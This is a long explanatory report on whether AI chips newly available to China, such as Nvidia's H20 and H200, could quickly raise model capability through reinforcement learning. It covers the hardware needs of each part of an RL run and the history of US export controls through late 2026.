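# Can newly arrived AI chips raise capability quickly through reinforcement learning?

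## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies use tens of thousands of them to train large language models and then to run those models for users. Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the leading chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of them can be sold to China. It has changed the rules several times since, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them, so a Chinese company may suddenly be able to buy large numbers of chips that it couldn't buy a few months earlier.

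A company that already has a good model and receives 100,000 new chips could use them to train a new model from scratch, which takes many months. It could instead give its existing model more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and its successes shape its later behaviour. Or it could leave the model as it is and let it compute for longer on each answer. Many people who argue about chip exports assume that reinforcement learning is the quick way to raise capability, and that even a chip poorly suited to training from scratch, such as Nvidia's H20, is good enough for it. To judge that assumption, a reader needs to know what hardware each of these uses requires.

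### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with instructions for computing with them. **Pretraining** sets most of those numbers by training the model to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous corpus. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to pretrain V4-Pro, its largest V4 model (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The result of pretraining is a **base model**, which writes fluently and contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet much use for a particular job.

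V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 per cent, on any one token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The parameters used for a token are called **active parameters**. Their number largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up.

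**Post-training** is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of requests with good responses and train the model to predict those responses, just as it predicted text before. *Controllable AI* (2026) holds that this stage mostly brings out and formats abilities the base model already has. In **reinforcement learning**, or RL, the model produces its own outputs and something scores them, so it has no example responses to copy. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise the expected value of R(x), where x is an output drawn from the model with weights θ and R(x) is that output's score, or reward. The reward may represent human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests.

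Real pipelines are more complicated than this. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports that leading models now also go through a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training. Nvidia's own version uses hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it software-engineering material. DeepSeek takes the base model and trains a separate specialist for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL. It then trains a single model to imitate all the specialists. A company with new chips can therefore use them at several points in the pipeline without repeating pretraining.

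Running a finished model, as happens in deployment, is called **inference**, and it has two phases. In **prefill**, the model reads all the input tokens in parallel, and the limit is the chip's arithmetic speed. In **decode**, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the active weights from its memory again, along with the **KV cache**, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. The chip does little arithmetic per byte fetched, so the limit in decode is **memory bandwidth**, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, measured in terabytes per second. **Inference-time compute** is the computation that a developer or user uses when running the model, on longer reasoning or on many attempts at the same problem.

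Three chips matter most here. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the American export thresholds, and it has low arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia degraded for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 rules, as Gregory Allen explained in written testimony to the House science committee in 2025. It is still far faster at arithmetic than the H20. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H800, and a rule of January 2026 lets Nvidia sell it to China under licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 as no longer Nvidia's best chip but still well suited to both large-scale training and inference.

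### One reinforcement-learning step on a coding task

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding models on tasks such as fixing a reported bug in a software project, and the sequence is typical. Each task comes with a written description of the issue, a copy of the code repository as it stood before the fix, and a set of tests. The system opens a sandbox, an isolated computer environment holding that repository, and the model works in it over many turns, reading files, running commands, editing code and looking at the results. When the model stops, the training software extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The outcome of the tests is the reward.

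One such attempt is called a **rollout**. The **environment** is the software the model works in, plus the means of scoring the attempt. The model writes every command and edit by ordinary token-by-token generation, so producing rollouts is inference. This is why people connect inference chips with training.

The model learns little from a single rollout, so the system makes several for the same task and compares them. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), Dong, Zhao and colleagues, who train models at the Chinese company Xiaomi, start by scoring each rollout 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. A rollout's "advantage" is its score minus the average of its group. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The weight update then makes the tokens of the successful rollouts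 more likely and those of the failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Dong and colleagues drop it. The task therefore has to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

After the update, the cycle begins again with the new weights. The number of rollouts per update varies widely. An academic experiment in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each, or 128 in total. Xiaomi's large runs, which mix coding with other kinds of task, used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088.

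The chips that compute the weight updates are the **learner**. In the simplest arrangement, generation and learning take turns, and chips sit idle until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes. **Asynchronous RL** avoids this wait by having one group of chips generate rollouts continuously while the learner, a separate group, trains on whichever ones have finished. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes this setup for its own training software. Because the two run at the same time, the learner has often changed the weights since a rollout began. A rollout's **staleness** is the number of updates by which the model that generated it lags behind the learner's current version, and developers can set a limit on it. In *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the learner discards any rollout more than a chosen number of steps old.

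### Why pretraining needs fast links and rollouts mostly do not

Large-scale training spreads each step over many chips. In the simplest method, data parallelism, every chip or small group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the predictions. Before the next step, all the copies have to combine their gradients and apply the same update, or they would become different models. A gradient contains one number per parameter. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the exchange at about 256 megabytes per update for a small model of 128 million parameters, at two bytes per number. The same calculation gives about 810 gigabytes for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

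*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that Llama's training required the chips to exchange gradients about every six seconds. If each exchange took a minute, training would take roughly ten times as long, and the chips would be idle for most of it. Splitting a large model's layers across chips adds further traffic within every step.

Pretraining therefore uses a **tightly coupled cluster**, in which very fast links join many chips so that they can work on one training step together. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that these links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Such a cluster is fragile, because one failed device can hold up all the rest. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Chips that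 are still crated in a warehouse, or scattered over a dozen data centres, do not yet form a cluster suitable for pretraining.

This rule reflects engineering difficulty rather than a physical limit. Avraham and colleagues themselves pretrained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over the ordinary internet in 40 days, using 330 contributing machines. They compressed what the machines sent and only occasionally averaged the machines' copies of the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* judges the approach technically feasible even at the size of leading models, though strictly harder than training in one place. But the run by Avraham and colleagues was small. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to active parameters times tokens, and by that measure DeepSeek's V4-Pro run was more than 350 times larger.

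Rollouts have no such exchange. One attempt to fix a bug needs nothing from another attempt, whether at the same bug or a different one, until the scores come together at the end. Pluralis Research's *RL Post-Training on Macs* takes this to an extreme, with 14 Apple computers generating rollouts for a learner on a single Nvidia chip, and none of them needing data from any other. Nan Jiang, an engineer at the cloud company Modal, draws the general distinction in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (2026): the learner is one tightly coupled job, whereas rollout generation is a fleet of separate serving jobs. (Modal rents out scattered chips, so it has an interest in the point, but the point follows from how the computation works.)

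A company placing new chips still has to group them, because a big model does not fit on one chip. Each copy that generates rollouts needs several chips with fast links between them. Each group also needs fresh weights from the learner during training, and Jiang puts a full set for a very large model at around 500 gigabytes. The learner computes gradients just as a pretraining run does, so it needs the same sort of cluster, though a smaller one.

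### Three claims in one

Public arguments about the H20 chip often mention inference, training and capability together. In *The H20 Problem* (April 2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that inference had become critical to developing leading models because inference chips generate training data, serve in reinforcement learning and improve a finished model's answers. All three uses are real, but they work on different timescales and face different obstacles. In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter in which 20 policy specialists called the H20 a "potent accelerator" of China's frontier capabilities because it was so good at inference. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) went further, saying that H20s had "directly enabled" R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

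The other side also abbreviates its argument. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). The remark describes the chip's place in Nvidia's range and leaves open whether an old chip generates rollouts well. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Anton Leicht reconstructs a more careful argument without quite endorsing it. On this argument, export controls exist to hold back frontier capability, and the H20 is not mainly a chip for increasing capability. The claim about the H20 still has to be shown.

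The first part of the claim is that new chips help immediately with inference, without any training, because the owner can serve more users or let the model think longer. The evidence for this would be measurements of how many tokens per second the chip produces with a given model, plus some sign that the owner was short of chips before. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. It also predicts a large boost to frontier development, but a count of users served cannot establish that.

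Another claim is that new chips speed up RL on an existing base model. Fast generation is necessary for this but not sufficient. If a run alternates between 60 minutes of rollouts and 40 minutes of everything else, chips that triple the speed of generation cut the rollouts to 20 minutes and the full cycle from 100 minutes to 60. The run then goes only about 1.7 times as fast. So the evidence has to cover the whole run, including the learner and the environments.

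The last claim is that the result is a visible jump in what the model can do. Finishing a training run in half the time produces the same model sooner, but it leads to a better one only if further training still improves the model. To judge this claim, a reader needs dated test scores from before and after, for models that share a base model. A jump could also come from inference alone, without any contribution from RL, if longer reasoning lets an unchanged model solve harder problems.

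Whether a model's capability has jumped depends on the measure. Researchers often report **pass@k**, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 10 per cent but a pass@10 of about 65 per cent, because the chance of ten straight failures is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Training that made the model solve those tasks reliably would look like a large improvement to a user who asks once, even though the model could already solve every task given enough tries.

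## Which chips may be sold to China, and why did inference chips become contested?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips an American company needs a licence to export, based mostly on numerical limits on a chip's specifications. Nvidia has more than once designed a chip for China that fell just within those limits. One of these, the H20, became controversial because the limits covered arithmetic performance but not memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal when a language model generates output.

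### What the limits measure

The main measure is **total processing performance**, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different precisions on one scale. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800.

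Under the first rules, of October 2022, a chip needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS was targeting big training clusters. Nvidia's H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, so it didn't need a licence. Somala's essay *Ban the H20*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how Chinese companies stockpiled H800s until BIS closed the gap in October 2023.

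The 2023 revision dropped the condition about links and added **performance density**, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip's computing power by combining many small chips, each below the TPP limit. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a licence whatever its density. For chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, the controls apply at a density of 1.6 or more, and for those between 1,600 and 2,400, they apply at 3.2 or more.

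Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, below 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below 3.2. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to roughly 15 per cent of the H100's, but had no reason to cut memory or memory bandwidth, which BIS did not count. According to Somala, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, against 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100.

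| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.4 | since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3.4 | since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | since April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | from its launch; easier review since January 2026 |

### The case against the H20

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress put the number of H20s already in China at roughly 1 million. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for over $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. The 1 million figure is uncertain. Somala cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024 and that most probably went to China. The Institute's figure looks like the same kind of estimate rather than a count of installed chips.

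The critics argued that BIS had set its limits when pretraining drove progress, and that inference had since become part of development. Somala makes the most ambitious version of this argument. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, produce solutions that developers can use to fine-tune a base model, and the improved model can then produce better solutions for the next round. Agents that learn by reinforcement learning must also constantly generate text. Somala expects AI systems to do AI research too, in which case more inference means more artificial researchers working in parallel, and a small early lead in inference capacity could become decisive. This last step is conjecture. Somala does not measure how fast such a loop would run, and concedes that the artificial researchers would also need training compute for their experiments.

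Somala quotes An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many of China's advertised "10,000-GPU clusters" were really disconnected chips spread over different sites. Such chips are poor for pretraining but usable for inference. They also stay useful for longer, because memory bandwidth has improved more slowly between generations than arithmetic speed has. Somala concludes that a late ban on inference chips is worth much less than an early one, since the chips China has already bought will keep working for years.

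Somala's argument about efficiency is less convincing. The essay says DeepSeek's R1 is about 27 times cheaper to run than OpenAI's o1, and reasons that with a thirtyfold efficiency advantage, China could do nearly twice as much inference as the United States on a fifteenth of the hardware. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if American companies keep running inefficient models after DeepSeek has published R1's weights and explained its methods.

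### Where the 20 per cent comes from

Much of this dispute relied on the claim that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The Institute for Progress made this claim, pointing out that the H100 was banned and the H20 was not. Somala says the figure refers to peak tokens per second at low batch sizes, when the chip is handling only a few requests at once. It appears to come from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in November 2023 that one of Nvidia's new chips for China would be more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. The H20 was not yet on sale, so SemiAnalysis was projecting from specifications rather than reporting a test.

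The specifications give almost that result. The H20 has 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and the H100 has 3.4, a ratio of 1.18. Memory bandwidth is almost the only limit on a chip's speed when it writes one token at a time for a few users, so 18 per cent more bandwidth makes it about 18 per cent faster. The figure therefore describes the H20's best case in decode. In prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's speed. Somala also points out that DeepSeek's attention method, which shrinks the KV cache by over 90 per cent, makes arithmetic the limit again for short and medium-length work, to the H20's disadvantage.

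The condition about batch size soon dropped out of the public argument. Twenty former officials and specialists wrote simply that the H20 outperformed the H100 in inference, in a July 2025 letter reported in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to the research organisation RAND, made the narrower and more defensible claim that no Chinese chip of the time matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

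### Ban and reversal, April to October 2025

The H20 was within the limits, so the Institute for Progress looked for another rule that might block its sale. A separate rule forbids exporting even uncontrolled chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", which BIS defines by computing power. The Institute calculated that, to stay below that threshold, the three buyers would have had to spread their 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s. That seemed implausible, since data centres gain so much from scale. The Institute also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule by training its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. The evidence for this was circumstantial, because Tencent had not disclosed how long the training took. The Institute inferred that the cluster was large because a smaller, legal one would have needed at least four months.

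BIS had already told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence for China, citing the supercomputer risk, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. By then Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, or about 375,000 chips at the average price of the large order.

The ban lasted three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months and met President Trump shortly before. According to The Decoder, American officials said the relaxation was meant to revive negotiations with China, and the Commerce Department was under orders to treat China leniently while Trump prepared to meet its president, Xi Jinping. The government does not seem to have changed its mind about what the chip could do. In August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15 per cent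 of the revenue.

Hardly any sales followed, as Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported selling only about $50 million worth, perhaps 4,000 chips, in the quarter to October 2025, and most of the 1.3 million on order never arrived. Nearly all the H20s in China therefore date from before the ban, and on these figures there are probably fewer than 1.5 million of them.

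### The case for selling

Nvidia called the July letter "misguided" and said that the H20 would "not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that sales would help America win the support of developers worldwide. Huang called the ban a failure that had only strengthened Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, and he has held that position since. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes an April 2026 interview in which he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

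Nvidia has an interest in this argument, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits. A chip company improves by spending its revenue on new designs and by having many programmers write and debug software for its chips. When a Chinese laboratory builds on Nvidia chips, Huawei has less revenue and fewer programmers working on its software. On this view, a ban would delay China briefly but make Huawei a stronger competitor.

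People who favour sales also say that Chinese chips would replace any that were banned, so a ban would reduce Nvidia's revenue without reducing China's computing power. The Institute for Progress replied that Huawei could not make enough chips. It estimated that Huawei's 910C had about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and expected Huawei to run short of parts after making about a million chips. Huawei had obtained many of the processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, and had stockpiled foreign memory before export controls on it took effect.

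The two arguments for selling are hard to reconcile. Whether H20 sales slow Huawei down depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If it can supply the whole market, each H20 sold displaces a Huawei chip, and sales do slow it down. But if it can make only a limited number and sells them all, each H20 is an extra chip for China and takes nothing from Huawei in the short run.

Events since then support the Institute's view on supply. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion, which they would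 not have done if they had enough good domestic chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes homemade chips as having cornered the Chinese market, and Huang told investors that Nvidia's share there had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But with Nvidia absent, Chinese chips could dominate the market even if there were too few of them to meet demand.

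Beijing's policy also gives Huang some support. It has restricted imports of Nvidia chips to reduce dependence on American technology, which makes sense only if its officials, like him, believe that those imports would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

### The H200: Washington permits, Beijing withholds

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rule implementing this decision (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, but it now judges each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, though it has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more memory bandwidth.

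The exporter must certify that the sales will not make American customers wait longer for their chips or divert factory capacity from them. This requirement addresses the Institute for Progress's objection to the H20, which was that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so each H20 took the place of a better chip for an American buyer. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States on the way there. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

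In 2025 the Institute for Progress asked BIS either to control any data-centre chip packaged with the fast memory that was already restricted when sold on its own, or to add memory bandwidth to its list of measures. BIS partly did this in April 2025, when its letter to Nvidia covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. That letter applied only to Nvidia and responded to a single product. In January 2026 BIS included memory bandwidth in a general rule, but used it to set the upper limit on the chips it was willing to license. The limit is more than 60 per cent above the H20's bandwidth and just above that of AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example.

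By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but deliveries stalled because China's National Development and Reform Commission had to approve every purchase. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee on 14 July that very few had shipped and called the quantity "trivial". That month Chinese officials told several companies that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese processors for inference where possible. American critics, by contrast, had worried mainly about China using imported chips for inference.

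The first sizeable deliveries of Nvidia H200s to China came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware says does not have the electricity to run them. AsiaOne reports that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong.

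On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts these sales at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not say how many chips this was, but even at a low price of $20,000 each it would be only 120,000. Most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong must have been unsold, or sold in another quarter.

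### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so neither Beijing's import approvals nor the American limits on direct shipments apply. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, effective 19 November.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, which 760 H200s exceed at about 15,800 each, so the rule affects any installation large enough to matter for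 a leading model. An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. Centres that already served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

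The rule applies to chips in the controlled categories. The Institute for Progress placed the H20 in lower categories, so the rule may well not cover a foreign data centre full of H20s.

Further limits are likely. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes several bills in Congress, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Huang, who had resigned in November, is back at Nvidia after Trump intervened. *Trump Just Got Handed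 a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that this has strengthened calls from both parties for tighter limits.

The H200 can still be approved for sale to China case by case, and the stock in Hong Kong is currently the closest thing to a large, sudden inflow of chips. 600,000 H200s have about four times the arithmetic capacity of the million H20s that alarmed Washington in 2025, and nearly three quarters of their memory bandwidth. Beijing could let them in within weeks if it chose to and could find the electricity to run them.

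## Which parts of a reinforcement-learning run can new chips take over?

Reinforcement learning is a loop with five parts. Chips generate rollouts, environments carry out the model's commands, a scoring step assigns rewards, the learner updates the weights, and a network returns the new weights to the rollout chips. Newly arrived chips can quickly take over rollout generation, even if they are in another city, but the learner is much harder to move or enlarge.

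### What each part needs

| Part | Main requirement | Can it be in another city? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout generation | Memory bandwidth, and enough memory for the model and its KV caches | Yes, if the chips sharing one copy of the model stay together |
| Environments | Ordinary processors and storage | Yes |
| Scoring | Ordinary processors for tests, some AI chips if a model does the judging | Yes |
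| Learner | Arithmetic speed, memory and very fast links | Yes, but only as a whole |
| Return of weights | A link fast enough for the size of the model | It connects the sites |

The training of INTELLECT-3, a model that the American company Prime Intellect announced on 26 November 2025, shows how these parts work in practice. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 4,000 sandboxes running at once to test the model's code. The team aimed to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine, because a sandbox is idle while the model is writing. At that density, about 16 machines would hold them all. The software that managed the sandboxes caused more trouble. When a standard system ran thousands of sandboxes, a single command could take 2.5 seconds, so the team had to write a replacement. Distance would add less delay. A message takes perhaps a fifth of a second to cross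 an ocean and back, so a rollout with 200 turns, the limit for the software-engineering tasks, would lose about 40 seconds.

Scoring takes little compute when it means running tests. But INTELLECT-3's developers also had a 7-billion-parameter model recheck the mathematics answers that a simpler program had marked wrong. Some RL methods use several extra models, and PPO, a common method described in *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs four models in total: the one in training, a frozen copy that keeps it from drifting too far, one that scores its answers and one that estimates what score to expect. The three extra models read text that already exists, so their work resembles prefill and depends on arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth.

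Rollouts are small files. INTELLECT-3's batches held 4,096 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens each. At eight bytes per token, enough to record the token and the probability the model gave it, a batch is at most about 2 gigabytes. The weights sent to the chips that generate rollouts are 212 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight.

### Counting the operations

To produce one token, a chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N for a model with N active parameters. The learner repeats this calculation for every token in the rollout, which takes another 2N per token, and then runs a backward pass to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about 4N per token because the learner computes two sets of gradients at each layer, one for the weights and one for the previous layer. Updating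 therefore takes about 6N operations per token, so generating T rollout tokens and updating on them takes about 8NT in total.

This count leaves out attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and takes a lot of compute in long rollouts. It also assumes that the learner trains on every token. If it trains on only half of them, because the system drops groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, the total falls to 5NT and generation's share rises from 25 to 40 per cent.

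RL and pretraining can be compared by counting the operations each takes, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that play chess. Suppose a developer trains a model of DeepSeek V4-Pro's size, with 49 billion active parameters, for 1,000 RL updates. Each update uses 25,088 rollouts, as in Xiaomi's large runs, and the average rollout has 30,000 tokens. The run would process about 750 billion tokens and take roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵, so this fairly large RL run would need about 3 per cent as many operations.

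But operation counts poorly predict how many chips each part needs. INTELLECT-3's system ran fastest when Senghaas and colleagues assigned 16 servers to the learner and 44 to rollouts, with eight H200s in each server. By the count above, generation needs only a third as many operations as updating, yet it used 2.75 times as many chips. Each operation therefore took about eight times as much chip time in generation as in updating. Discarded rollouts account for part of this difference, but most of it probably comes from limited memory bandwidth, since a chip in decode spends much of its time waiting for data.

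Chips with slow arithmetic can therefore be good value for rollouts. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares the H800, which it prices at $2.00 an hour, with the BI-V150, which it prices at $0.22. The BI-V150 has a tenth of the H800's arithmetic speed and a quarter of its memory bandwidth, so each dollar spent on it buys slightly less arithmetic but more than twice the bandwidth.

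### Why the learner has to stay together

Like a pretraining cluster, the learner has to combine the gradients from all its chips at every update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives the size of a 32-billion-parameter model's gradients as 128 gigabytes. With four groups of learner chips, each exchange moves hundreds of gigabytes. Even one set of gradients would take 17 minutes to cross a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, compared with less than three seconds at the 400 gigabits per second of INTELLECT-3's cluster network.

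The learner's chips also have to be closely connected, because training takes so much memory. Besides the weights, they have to store the gradients, the optimiser's running records and the intermediate results for each rollout. Senghaas and colleagues calculate that the intermediate results for one 48,000-token rollout take up about 18 gigabytes, even with a technique that saves only a few of them and recomputes the rest. They split the model across groups of 32 chips, which had to exchange pieces of it throughout every step. Because one faulty connection slows the whole group, they tested the network before every run.

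The learner can still be much smaller than a pretraining cluster. In the V4-Pro example, it performs about 2.3 per cent as many operations as pretraining did. If it runs for as long as pretraining did, and its chips work as efficiently, it needs about one fortieth as many chips. To finish in a tenth of that time, it needs nearly a quarter as many, all connected by fast links. The need for fast links may ease, since *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* also proposes a way for separate learner groups to exchange much less data.

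### Taking turns or working at the same time

The table compares asynchronous RL with synchronous RL, in which generation and learning alternate. It assumes that generating a batch and training on it each take one period, and that the original model is version 0.

| Period | Synchronous: all chips | Asynchronous: rollout chips | Asynchronous: learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate batch 1 with version 0 | Generate batch 1 with version 0 | Waits |
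| 2 | Train on batch 1, making version 1 | Generate batch 2 with version 0 | Trains on batch 1, making version 1 |
| 3 | Generate batch 2 with version 1 | Generate batch 3 with version 1 | Trains on batch 2, making version 2 |
| 4 | Train on batch 2, making version 2 | Generate batch 4 with version 2 | Trains on batch 3, making version 3 |

After four periods, the synchronous system has made two updates and the asynchronous one has made three. From then on, the asynchronous system updates every period, twice as often as the synchronous one. The drawback is that in period 3 its learner, which already holds version 1, trains on rollouts from version 0.

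The table overstates the advantage of the asynchronous system because that system has an extra group of chips. Splitting a fixed number of chips between generation and training doesn't by itself make a run faster. If 100 chips take 30 minutes to generate a batch and then 10 minutes to train on it, a cycle lasts 40 minutes. If 75 of those chips generate while the other 25 train, each stage takes 40 minutes, so a cycle still lasts 40 minutes.

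The gain on a fixed number of chips comes mostly from not waiting for slow rollouts. Li and colleagues found that a model's attempts at the same task can differ tenfold in length. INTELLECT-3's system started a new rollout as soon as a group of old ones finished, so the chips were never idle.

That system also replaced the weights while rollouts were in progress. It briefly paused generation, loaded the new weights and resumed each rollout where it had stopped. Without this feature, each update took more than twice as long. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) notes that replacing weights mid-rollout means later actions may come from a newer version of the model than earlier ones.

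### Why old rollouts can destabilise learning

The learner makes each token in a rollout more or less likely according to the rollout's advantage. If an older version of the model wrote the token, rather than the current one, the learner corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by the probability that the current model gives the token, divided by the probability that the older version gave it.

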